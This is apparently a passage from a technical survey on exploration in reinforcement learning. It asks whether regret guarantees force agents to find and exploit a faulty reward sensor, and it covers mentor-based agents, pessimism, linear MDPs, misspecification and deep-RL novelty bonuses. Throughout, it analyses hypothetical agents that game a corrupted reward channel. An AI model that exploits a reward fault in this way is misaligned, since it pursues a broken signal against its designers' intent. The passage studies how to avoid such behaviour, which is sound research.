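Another approach is to let a mentor, such as a human, take the risks. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to the mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over. Its initial uncertainty is limited, so it has only so much to learn, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. It is not guaranteed to match the best policy, though it may surpass the mentor.

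The test used a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start and traps that give a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

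A bug that the mentor never touches can still attract Mentee. When Mentee acts for itself, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward, and the 0.5875 above shows that this plan can include an untested action. Mentee can also generalise from what it has seen, so if its model predicts a reward of 1 in room 10, it walks there even if the mentor has never left room 1. Cohen and colleagues state that only the agent's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction while it is exploiting.

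An earlier algorithm by Kosoy, for environments with finitely many states, has a stricter rule. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, so it never triggers a bug that requires an action the mentor never takes. However, the algorithm's guarantee of near-optimal reward assumes that the mentor has some chance of taking the best action. If the best policy for the implemented reward uses the sensor, a mentor who never goes to room 10 violates that assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies. If the mentor enters room 10 even once, the rule allows the agent to repeat the actions that led there.

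### Asking for help without seeing the reward

The work on asking for help goes further and removes the reward from what the agent observes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the payoff at each step be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. It never observes them. All it can do is ask a mentor what they would do in the present situation x, and use the answer in similar situations. This relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in x, and μ(x,a) for the payoff of action a there. For some constant L and all situations x and x′,

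|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

In words, copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation costs little.

That alone isn't enough. They prove that if the agent asks in a vanishing fraction of steps, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another. In sections where it has never asked, it has to guess between two actions. For example, with 10,000 sections, L = 1, a million steps and too few questions to cover more than a handful of sections, each wrong guess adds 0.000025 to the risk on average. Half a million wrong guesses leave a chance of survival of about 4 in a million.

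The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Its total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the planned length of the run grows, and so does the fraction of steps in which it asks.

The 2025 paper extends this to reward. Plaut and colleagues show that regret and the number of questions both still grow more slowly than time, even though the agent never restarts, some actions are irreversible, and there may be infinitely many states. Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then chooses their own actions, so falling into the cellar counts against the agent, whereas under Mentee's guarantee it doesn't. But the agent must ask often. For a run of T steps with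 situations described by n numbers, the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent asks on about 3 percent of steps for n = 1, 10 percent for n = 2 and 53 percent for n = 10.

The agent's record contains only situations, its own actions and the mentor's answers, so the sensor's reading can't influence its behaviour. This is useful against reward bugs because even if the agent reached room 10 by mistake and the sensor gave 1, it would be no more likely to return. Plaut and colleagues note that their guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. If the intended reward satisfies it, the guarantee covers that reward too, whereas none of the standard exploration guarantees extends to the intended reward in this way.

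The agent therefore won't deliberately use a bug that the mentor never touches, though the theorem allows it to do so occasionally by mistake. The agent gives up learning from reward altogether, so it cannot discover anything that works better than what the mentor does. If the mentor exploits a bug without realising it, the agent copies that too.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the reward but reverse the principle behind R-max. Their agent judges each plan by how it does in the worst case among the world models the agent finds most plausible. The more pessimistic the designers make the agent, the more models it considers. In room 1, the agent knows what work earns. As long as the walk to room 10 earns nothing in at least one of these models, the agent values the walk at nothing and stays. The agent would hardly learn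 anything by itself, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove two results under an assumption about the models the agent considers. First, the agent's value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and the mentor steps in ever more rarely. Second, the agent can be made pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as the designers choose, it doesn't cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers don't have to specify which events they are worried about.

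"The sensor in room 10 gives a reward" is an unprecedented event if the mentor has never set off the sensor. Of the promises that let the agent learn from reward in general environments, this one comes closest to keeping the agent away from a bug that hasn't been triggered. But once the mentor has set off the sensor by accident, the reading is part of the agent's experience, and nothing in the guarantee discourages the agent from going back. The agent also avoids causing unprecedented events that the designers would have welcomed.

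### Exploring less

None of this helps if no mentor is available. Kawaguchi keeps a self-directed, optimistic agent but requires it to come close only to the best value it could estimate after h more observations of each state-action pair, not to the true optimum. The designers choose h, and the agent is only as optimistic as h more observations could justify. After trying an action n times, it acts as if the next h tries would all lead to the best possible state, so these imagined outcomes have a weight of h/(n + h) in its estimate. With h = 8, this weight falls to about 1 percent after 800 tries, when an ordinary bonus proportional to 1/√n is still at 3.5 percent of its initial size.

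Deliberate exploration then ends within a number of steps of order

h·S·A/(ε²(1−γ)²) · ln(SA/δ)

With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = δ = 0.1 and h = 8, this is about 8.5 million, compared with 200 billion for the R-max bound.

When n is zero, the weight is 1 for any h above zero, so the agent is as optimistic as R-max about an action it has never taken. The saving therefore doesn't come from leaving actions untried. Kawaguchi's analysis for finite state spaces also assumes the reward function is known. In the ten rooms, the agent would know from the start that the sensor gives 1 and would only have to find the way to it.

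The agent can still miss the bug through bad luck. If episodes again last ten steps and the door into room 10 opens with probability 0.6, walking there earns 0.6 on average, while work earns 0.5. With h = 1, failing on the first two attempts, which has probability 0.16, lowers the agent's hopeful estimate to 1/3, and it returns to work for good. The agent would miss a real prize behind the same door just as often, so reducing h is a way to save time, not to avoid errors in the reward.

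### Why reward alone cannot settle the matter

Each of these methods protects against a bug by making the agent less able to find good things that nobody foresaw. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward channels explains why some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Its no-free-lunch result, the lower bound on regret described earlier, implies that a rule that uses only observed reward must treat a faulty sensor and a genuine reward alike, either pursuing both or avoiding both.

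The same paper examines two additions, one of which is information about a state's reward that comes from outside that state. If the agent can learn in room 1 what room 10 is worth, from a supervisor or from several independent sensors elsewhere, a fault confined to room 10 can't corrupt all the evidence. Mentors also provide such information, because their choices reveal what they value without using the reward channel.

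The other is randomisation, which the paper calls quantilisation. The agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. Suppose a building has 100 rooms, of which at most 3 are faulty and 30 read at least 0.8. An agent that goes for the highest reading ends up in a faulty room if one of them reads 1 and no working room does. An agent that picks at random among the 30 lands in a faulty room at most 10 percent of the time, so its average intended reward is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the paper's gridworld experiments, ordinary Q-learning got a high observed reward but a low true one, and the quantilising agents got more true reward despite getting less observed reward.

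Randomisation gives up low regret in implemented reward, since the agent settles for less than the highest reading. It works only where there are many good options and few faulty ones. In the ten rooms there is one kind of honest work and one faulty sensor, so a random choice between them would still exploit the bug half the time. Unlike pessimism, randomisation doesn't keep the agent away from the bug, because the agent has to visit every room before it chooses, which it can't do safely in a building with a cellar.

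## Does the guarantee survive when there are too many states to count?

The regret bounds so far grow with the number of states, because the agent learns about each state separately. Suppose the agent in the ten rooms sees through a camera with 100 black-or-white pixels, which can produce 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰. If each image is a state, the bound √(H²SAK) falls below the largest possible loss, 1 per episode, only after about 2.5 × 10³² episodes. Text is worse, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ passages of 20 words. If the light keeps changing, the agent may never see the same image twice, so R-max would treat every state as unknown forever.

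A better algorithm can't fix this, because the lower bounds grow with the number of states too. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) conclude in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* that learning in an enormous state space is hard for any algorithm unless the problem has more structure. The number of states is also a poor predictor of practical difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues enumerated benchmark environments, some with over 100 million states, and found that the bound S × A × T had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the number of steps that PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, needed to solve them.

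Theorists therefore assume that the agent can use what it learns in one state to learn something about others, and they replace the number of states in the guarantee with a measure of how much there is to learn.

### Features instead of a table

The simplest assumption of this kind is the linear MDP. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give the agent a feature vector φ(x,a) for each state x and action a. This is a list of d numbers that describes the pair, scaled so that its length is at most 1. At each step h of an episode, both the rewards and the transitions must be linear in these features:

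r_h(x,a) = φ(x,a)·θ_h and P_h(x′|x,a) = φ(x,a)·μ_h(x′)

The agent knows φ but not θ_h or μ_h, and the length of θ_h is at most √d. Because the rewards and transitions are linear in φ, the action values of every policy are too, so the agent has to learn only d weights for each step of the episode, however many states there are.

Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), replans before every episode. It works backwards from the last step to the first, and at each step h it does the following:

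1. **Add up the data.** It computes the matrix Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ, where the sum runs over the pairs it has tried at step h in earlier episodes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, usually 1.
2. **Fit the weights.** It computes w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ·[r + max Q(x′,a′)], a least-squares fit to the rewards it received plus the values it has just calculated for the states that followed.
3. **Add a bonus.** It sets Q(x,a) = w·φ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), capped at H.

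During the episode, the algorithm always takes the action with the highest Q. As in MBIE-EB, the bonus keeps Q above the true optimal value with high probability.

The matrix Λ replaces the visit counts. Jin, Yang and colleagues interpret m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples the agent has in the direction of φ. The bonus is then β/√m. An ordinary table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA. In that case Λ is diagonal, and a pair the agent has tried n times gets a bonus of β/√(n+λ).

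With β of order dH, up to logarithmic factors, the regret over T = KH steps is of order √(d³H³T), which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper, reduces this to d√(H³K), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features and ten-step episodes, this bound is about 632√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the earlier derivation, the chance that the agent has not used a bug with a gain of 0.5 after 100 million episodes is then at most about 13 percent, whether there are ten states or 10³⁰. This holds only if the buggy environment is itself a linear MDP with the given features.

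### Directions instead of rooms

The argument about two buildings still works if both buildings belong to the class. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses two environments that agree everywhere except at one state-action pair, where the chance of reaching a good state is slightly above one half in one environment and slightly below it in the other. In at least one of them, the agent must take the worse action at least

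(H−t)²/(256Δ²) · log K

times on average, where t is the step at which the choice comes up and Δ is the smallest loss from a wrong action. With ten-step episodes, t = 2, Δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is about 345 times. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that, for any algorithm, there is some linear MDP with regret of order at least Hd/Δ. The need to explore therefore grows with the number of features.

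The agent no longer has to visit every room. Suppose it has read the sensor in one room 99 times, always getting 0, and the feature vector φ for that reading has length 1. A second room, which the agent has never entered, has the same feature vector. With λ = 1, the entry of Λ in this direction is 99 + 1 = 100, so φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is 1/100 and the bonus for the unvisited room is only 0.1β, whereas an agent that kept a table would give it the full β.

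If the second room differs slightly, part of its feature vector points in a direction the agent hasn't tried. With two features, the bonus and the highest reward that a linear MDP allows in that room depend on the size of this part:

| Component in the untried direction | Bonus | Highest reward the class allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10β | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14β | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.51β | 0.71 |
| 1 | β | 1 |

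The last column follows from the limit on the length of θ, which is √2 here. If the familiar direction has reward 0, a component of size u in the untried direction can add at most u√2 to the reward. Small bonuses are therefore justified within the class, since they occur only where a large surprise is impossible. A sensor that wrongly gives a reward of 1 must have visibly different features from everything that gives 0, and that difference also gives it a bonus.

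### A fault that the features cannot express

Now suppose the sensor in the second room is faulty and gives a reward of 1, even though the two rooms have identical features. No θ can assign two different rewards to the same feature vector, so the building isn't a linear MDP with these features and the theorem doesn't cover it. The bonus is still the same for both rooms, so the agent has no particular reason to enter the second one.

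Even an accidental visit to the faulty room hardly helps. After 99 readings of 0 and one of 1, the estimated reward is 1/101, or about 0.01, for both rooms. An agent with a table would record the 1 for the faulty room and go back, but the linear agent can't represent the difference between the rooms, so it can't learn to prefer the faulty one.

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) consider the simpler case of slot machines (bandits). When several actions share the same features, the algorithm can pick one to represent them all without changing the main theorem. An agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee without ever trying the faulty sensor.

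Theorists call this kind of mismatch misspecification, and some theorems tolerate it at a price. Jin, Yang and colleagues call an environment ζ-approximately linear if some linear MDP matches its rewards and transition probabilities to within ζ at every state-action pair. With a larger bonus, LSVI-UCB then has regret of order

√(d³H³T) + ζdHT

up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows in proportion to time, so the average loss no longer has to shrink to zero. It comes to ζdH² per episode. For the two identical-looking rooms, the best single estimate is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both, so ζ is at least 0.5. With 20 features and ten-step episodes, the added term is then at least 1,000 per episode, when no agent can lose more than 10. To force the agent to exploit a bug with a gain of 0.5, ζ would have to be below 0.00025, ignoring constants.

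The larger bonus doesn't help the agent identify the faulty room either. It contains an extra part proportional to ζ√(kd)·H in episode k, which offsets the growth of Λ. Even for a pair that the agent has tried in every episode, this part settles at about ζH√d instead of vanishing. The bonus therefore keeps raising the agent's value estimate for the faulty room, but it does so equally for every room that looks the same.

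*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same kind of added term. It studies an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy, a set-up that resembles the training of language models. The bound adds ηH³ζ² per episode, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Because the error ζ is squared, small errors add much less to the bound. With η = 1 and H = 10, the term is below 0.5 once ζ is below about 0.022, but for the two rooms it is still 250. Regret here is measured in reward minus the penalty, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for LSVI-UCB. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) likewise adds a fixed loss per round for misspecification in contextual bandits.

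All these results measure the error at the worst state-action pair, so a million good sensors do not offset a single faulty one. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives better bounds when the error is limited only locally and may be large elsewhere. These bounds help if the agent's policies rarely reach the states where the error is large, but they are less useful for a bug worth exploiting, because a policy that exploits the bug reaches those states in every episode.

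### Features that are nearly right

Requiring a very small ζ is reasonable because theorists have shown that much larger errors can make the features useless. The standard example is a needle-in-a-haystack search, in which one action out of many gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. A single faulty sensor produces the same pattern of rewards.

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) explains how features can fit this reward closely without helping the agent find it. If d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε², we can give k actions feature vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. Some linear function of the features then matches the rewards to within ε, whichever action is rewarded. For a million actions and an error of 0.1, this takes about 11,000 features. We can choose the features before choosing the rewarded action, so they contain no information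 about which action it is. Lattimore and colleagues show that the agent must try (k+1)/2 actions on average in the worst case, which is about half a million in this example.

A good fit is much more informative when it uses only a few features. Lattimore and colleagues prove that when d features fit every reward to within ε, an agent can get within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best action by trying at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. With 20 features and an error of 0.01, it needs about 104 tries to get within 0.15 of the best, even if there are a million actions. Since the fit has to hold for the implemented reward, a sensor that gives a reward of 1 among lookalikes that give 0 would violate the assumption.

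Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) find in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the problem. This happens even when the action values of every policy are linear to within an error of order √(H/d). It also happens when every action has a fixed outcome and the agent knows all the transitions in advance, so not knowing the reward is enough to make the problem hard. The difficulty remains even if the rule for choosing the best action is exactly linear.

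Du and colleagues left open whether exactly linear optimal action values would be enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) shows that they aren't. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) prove that finding a near-optimal policy is computationally hard under an assumption stronger than linear optimal values but weaker than linear values for all policies. This obstacle is separate from the number of samples needed. Linear MDPs avoid these results because their transitions are linear too.

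### Broader measures of complexity

Several measures extend the guarantees beyond linear MDPs. They apply to an agent that chooses its value estimates from some class of candidate functions.

Bellman rank is one of the earliest measures of whether efficient exploration is possible when there are too many states to count. It is based on the Bellman error, the difference between the value that a candidate value function assigns to a state-action pair and the reward plus the value it assigns to the next state. The rank is low if a few numbers summarise the average errors of all candidates under all policies. In a linear MDP, it is at most d, the number of features. The OLIVE algorithm needs few samples when the Bellman rank is low, but it is not computationally efficient in general.

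The eluder dimension of a function class measures how long an agent can keep meeting points whose values it can't predict from earlier ones. A new point is independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier points but disagree on the new one. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives examples of classes that have a small eluder dimension but can't be represented as low-dimensional linear models.

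Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi combine the two ideas by applying the eluder dimension to average Bellman errors. Their Bellman eluder dimension is low for every problem with a low Bellman rank or a low eluder dimension. The number of samples needed by their optimistic algorithm, GOLF, is polynomial in this dimension and doesn't depend on the number of states. The guarantee requires that the class contain the true optimal values and that one step of backward planning from any function in the class give another function in the class. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the measure to agents that plan for the worst case among a range of possible dynamics.

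Another measure, coverability, describes the environment more than the function class. Its coefficient, C, is high when no single mixture of data could represent what every policy visits. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports a known regret bound of order √(KC) and tries to match it under privacy constraints.

The most general of these measures is the decision-estimation coefficient, from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). It is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy choice can achieve in the next round, given the agent's current estimate of the environment, after subtracting a term for the information gained about which environment is real. It yields both a lower bound on regret for every algorithm and a method for deciding how much to explore. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms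 for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) notes that the lower bounds come from comparing two environments, as in the argument about the two buildings. The upper bound also includes a term for estimating the environment, which is at most the logarithm of the number of candidate models. According to *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025), closing the gap between the two bounds remains a largely unsolved problem.

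All these guarantees still require a class that can represent the environment, including the bug. For example, Kawaguchi's method for continuous states can handle an unknown reward if the reward is a weighted sum of functions the agent already knows.

### Would a richer class restore coverage?

The designers could choose a class that includes isolated faults. A faulty sensor would then no longer make the class misspecified, and the guarantee would again require the agent to find any fault worth exploiting. But the agent would need more samples because the class would contain more possibilities.

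If at most one of a million sensors is faulty and the class allows the fault to be anywhere, the eluder dimension of the class is a million, because the next sensor might read 1 however many have read 0. Finding the faulty sensor takes about half a million readings on average, as in the haystack example. Lattimore and colleagues point out that adding possibilities to a class cannot reduce the number of tries required in the worst case, so enlarging this class would not shorten the search.

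The problem is even worse in a linear MDP. Suppose a million rooms have two actions each, and the designers add a separate feature for every state-action pair. The number of features rises from 20 to about two million. Since the regret of LSVI-UCB is of order √(d³H³T), its bound becomes about 30 million times larger, and the agent needs about 10¹⁵ times as many episodes for the same guarantee. With a feature for every pair, the linear model is equivalent to a table and has the same limitations. Replacing the linear functions with a neural network doesn't help in the worst case either. Du and colleagues note that their lower bounds also apply to neural networks, because these can represent every linear function.

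Faults that follow a pattern add much less to the regret bound. Suppose all the sensors from one supplier fail in damp rooms, and one extra feature marks the readings from that supplier's sensors in those rooms. The number of features rises from 20 to 21, and the regret bound rises by about 8 percent. What the agent learns from a few of these sensors applies to the rest, so it can find and exploit the fault throughout the building without testing each room. The designers need features that distinguish the supplier and the damp, but they don't need to know that the fault exists.

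This also changes what they can infer from a long run of honest behaviour. If the agent's class includes that feature, such a run is evidence that the supplier's sensors don't share a fault worth exploiting. It is very weak evidence about whether a particular sensor is broken, because an agent with a guarantee for this class might never have tried that sensor.

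## Do the exploration bonuses of deep reinforcement learning inherit the guarantee?

Deep reinforcement learning estimates values with a neural network, and nobody can check whether a network trained on video-game images belongs to a class the theorems cover. Researchers have still borrowed the exploration bonus from the provable algorithms. They compute a number i for how new a situation is, add it with weight β to the environment's reward e, and train the agent on the total, e + βi. The best-known of these bonuses date from 2015 to 2022, and recent papers still build on them.

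### What the proofs need from a bonus

MBIE-EB, the tabular algorithm with a bonus of β/√n, owes its guarantee to four things:

1. The estimated value plus the bonus never falls below the true optimal value, even for a pair the agent has never tried.
2. The bonus shrinks as evidence comes in, roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n tries.
3. The value estimates carry the bonus back, step by step, to the states where the agent starts.
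4. The agent acts on the raised values, and goes on doing so until it has tried each promising pair often enough.

If the first, third or fourth condition fails, part of the environment may never be visited. If the second fails, the effect depends on whether the bonus shrinks too fast or too slowly. When rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of n rewards is typically off by 0.5/√n, which is 0.005 after 10,000 tries. A bonus of 1/n has by then fallen to 0.0001, which is too small to cover the error, so a run of bad luck can make the agent abandon the better of two actions. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm with a bonus of at most β/n can be PAC-MDP, whatever the value of β. A bonus that shrinks too slowly mostly wastes time, though one that never shrinks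 can do worse.

### Counting frames that never repeat

In a video game almost every frame is new, so true counts are nearly always zero. Bellemare and colleagues replace them with pseudo-counts, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns each frame a probability based on the frames so far. Let ρ be the probability of a frame x, and ρ′ the probability the model would assign to x after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ frames, then

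ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A model that counts exactly, trained on 100 frames of which 2 were x, has ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. A model that generalises can assign a probability of 0.01 to a frame that was not in its training data, because the frame resembles others that were. If training on the frame once would raise this probability to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is already 99.

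That is useful when frames differ only in trivial ways, but a faulty sensor that looks like 99 working ones also starts with a count of 99 and a small bonus. The linear agent had the same problem with rooms that had identical features. A deep agent has a slight advantage because its value network receives the whole frame. If the two rooms differ in any visible way, the agent can still learn from an accidental visit to go back.

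The bonus also depends only on the frame, not on the action. An agent that has often stood in room 10 and gone "back" gets no extra bonus for trying "right" there unless that leads to a new frame. It can therefore miss a reward bug, because a sensor can give a wrong number without changing the frame.

How fast the bonus shrinks depends on how the density model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the model's learning rate to decay, and Bellemare and colleagues show that pseudo-counts grow in proportion to true counts only if the rate decays at about 1/n. Suppose the model gives the n-th frame a weight of n^(−2/3). For a frame that makes up 1 percent of the first million frames, the true count is 10,000 but the pseudo-count is about 100, so the bonus is ten times too large. This error slows exploration but doesn't reduce how much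 the agent eventually covers.

The size of the bonus is more worrying. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), and they chose the 0.05 from a coarse search over settings rather than to keep value estimates above the true values. The β in Strehl and Littman's proof came to about 31 for an environment with only ten states.

The bonus still worked well. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 trap-filled rooms and few rewards, most published agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues also tested the bonus with A3C, another learning algorithm, on 60 games. A3C failed to do at least 50 percent better than random play on 15 of them without the bonus and on 10 with it.

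Hashing is a simpler way to count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a method by Tang and colleagues that turns each state into a short code and counts codes in a table. These counts are exact, so a bonus of β/√n shrinks at the right rate for each code, but states with the same code share a count. If room 10 has the same code as a room the agent has entered 10,000 times, its bonus is 1 percent of the bonus for a code counted once. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a variant by Martin and colleagues that computes pseudo-counts from features. In every version, the designer's choice of which states count as similar determines which bugs look new to the agent.

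### Networks that start out pessimistic

A bonus added to the reward reaches the agent only after it has taken the action. This matters little in a table that starts with high values, but neural networks usually start with outputs near zero. If no reward is negative, zero is the lowest possible value. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0.1 and 1. If an agent's value estimates start at zero and it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it picks its first action at random, receives a positive reward, and repeats that action forever. A novelty bonus makes this worse because it raises the estimate of the action already taken.

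In the ten rooms, such an agent might begin by working. It receives 0.05 plus a bonus, while its estimated value for "right" stays at zero, so it never leaves room 1. Starting the network with high outputs doesn't help for long, because training it on some states also changes its outputs for states it hasn't visited.

Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the network. Their algorithm, OPIQ, uses

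Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C/(N(s,a) + 1)^M

both to choose actions and to compute the value of the next state. With C = 10 and M = 2, an untried action gets an extra 10 and an action tried once gets 2.5. The agent in room 1 would then try "right" on its second step. In a table, with M at least 1, they prove a regret bound of order √(H⁴SAT), the same as for UCB-H, the optimistic Q-learning algorithm they build on. They also prove that without the optimism in choosing actions, regret can grow in proportion to time even in simple environments. The argument that low regret forces an agent to find the bug then has nothing to start from.

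They tested this with DQN, which uses a deep network to estimate action values, on three tasks:

- On a chain of 100 states, over 20 runs, DQN with a pseudo-count bonus could not reliably find the goal. OPIQ did much better.
- In a maze that pays only at the goal, over 8 runs, OPIQ reached the goal and none of the competing methods did.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, over 4 runs, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in a quarter of the usual training time, significantly more than the others.

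The maze experiment also shows that the optimistic term made the difference. One stripped-down version of OPIQ differed from DQN with pseudo-counts only in adding that term when choosing actions, and it found the goal. With images, though, N(s,a) is again an approximate count, so OPIQ still can't tell a faulty sensor from things that look like it if the counting scheme counts them together.

### Prediction error and the pull of noise

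Another family of bonuses does without counts. The agent learns to predict what will happen next and receives a bonus equal to its error, on the theory that it predicts badly where it has seen little. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tried this on 14 Atari games, and on 7 of them it learned faster than three other exploration methods. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), by Pathak and colleagues, makes the prediction in a learned feature space φ. One network learns φ by guessing which action led from one state to the next, a second predicts the next state's features, and the bonus is

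i = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Errors have causes besides lack of data. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists three: the outcome may be random, the model may be too limited or lack information it needs, and training may fail to find the best predictor. Randomness leads to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next picture.

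Suppose each step of work in room 1 lights a pixel with probability one half. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. With β = 1, an episode of work is then worth 0.5 in reward and 2.5 in bonus, while the walk to the faulty sensor is worth 1. An agent with any β above 0.2 would keep working even if it knew all about the sensor. The designers want the agent to work, but it would do so only because the noise happened to be in room 1.

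Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. In their set-up, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't predict which side it will be on next. The agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400, while PPO with no bonus scored 2,497.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), removes the randomness from the prediction target by changing what the agent predicts. A network f with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to produce the same list for observations the agent has collected, and the bonus is its squared error, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖². The target depends only on the observation, so an unpredictable next state doesn't by itself make the error persist.

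They trained agents on six hard games for 1.97 billion frames each:

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

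The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall!, neither RND nor PPO found any positive reward, though people score thousands of points. Both would also have missed an error in the reward function in the places where people score those points.

Part of the difficulty is that RND gives little weight to distant bonuses. Its value estimates discount future bonuses by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a bonus 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its size and one 500 steps away for 0.7 percent. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues tried a discount factor of 0.999 for the bonus, but performance got worse.

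They also describe a level where exploration fails for a reason similar to the one in the ten rooms. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the agent can finish only by saving two keys for the last two doors. Opening an easier door gives an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys is too small to make up for this, and the agent rarely finds the right plan by chance. They conclude that RND can handle the consequences of short-term decisions but not exploration that needs coordinated decisions over a long time. An algorithm with a guarantee that covered the game would have to try saving the keys, just as R-max has to walk away from work.

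No theorem relates RND's error to 1/√n. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to fill this gap by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, so that the bonus's convergence can be analyzed. But the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which, according to the paper, may not hold when a neural network produces them.

### Counts reward variety, which need not be evidence

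Counts, like prediction errors, can be vulnerable to noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) gives an example using a hypothetical machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action is a permanent choice between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display showing random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent hears the alarm in either mode, so play offers no information that inspection lacks.

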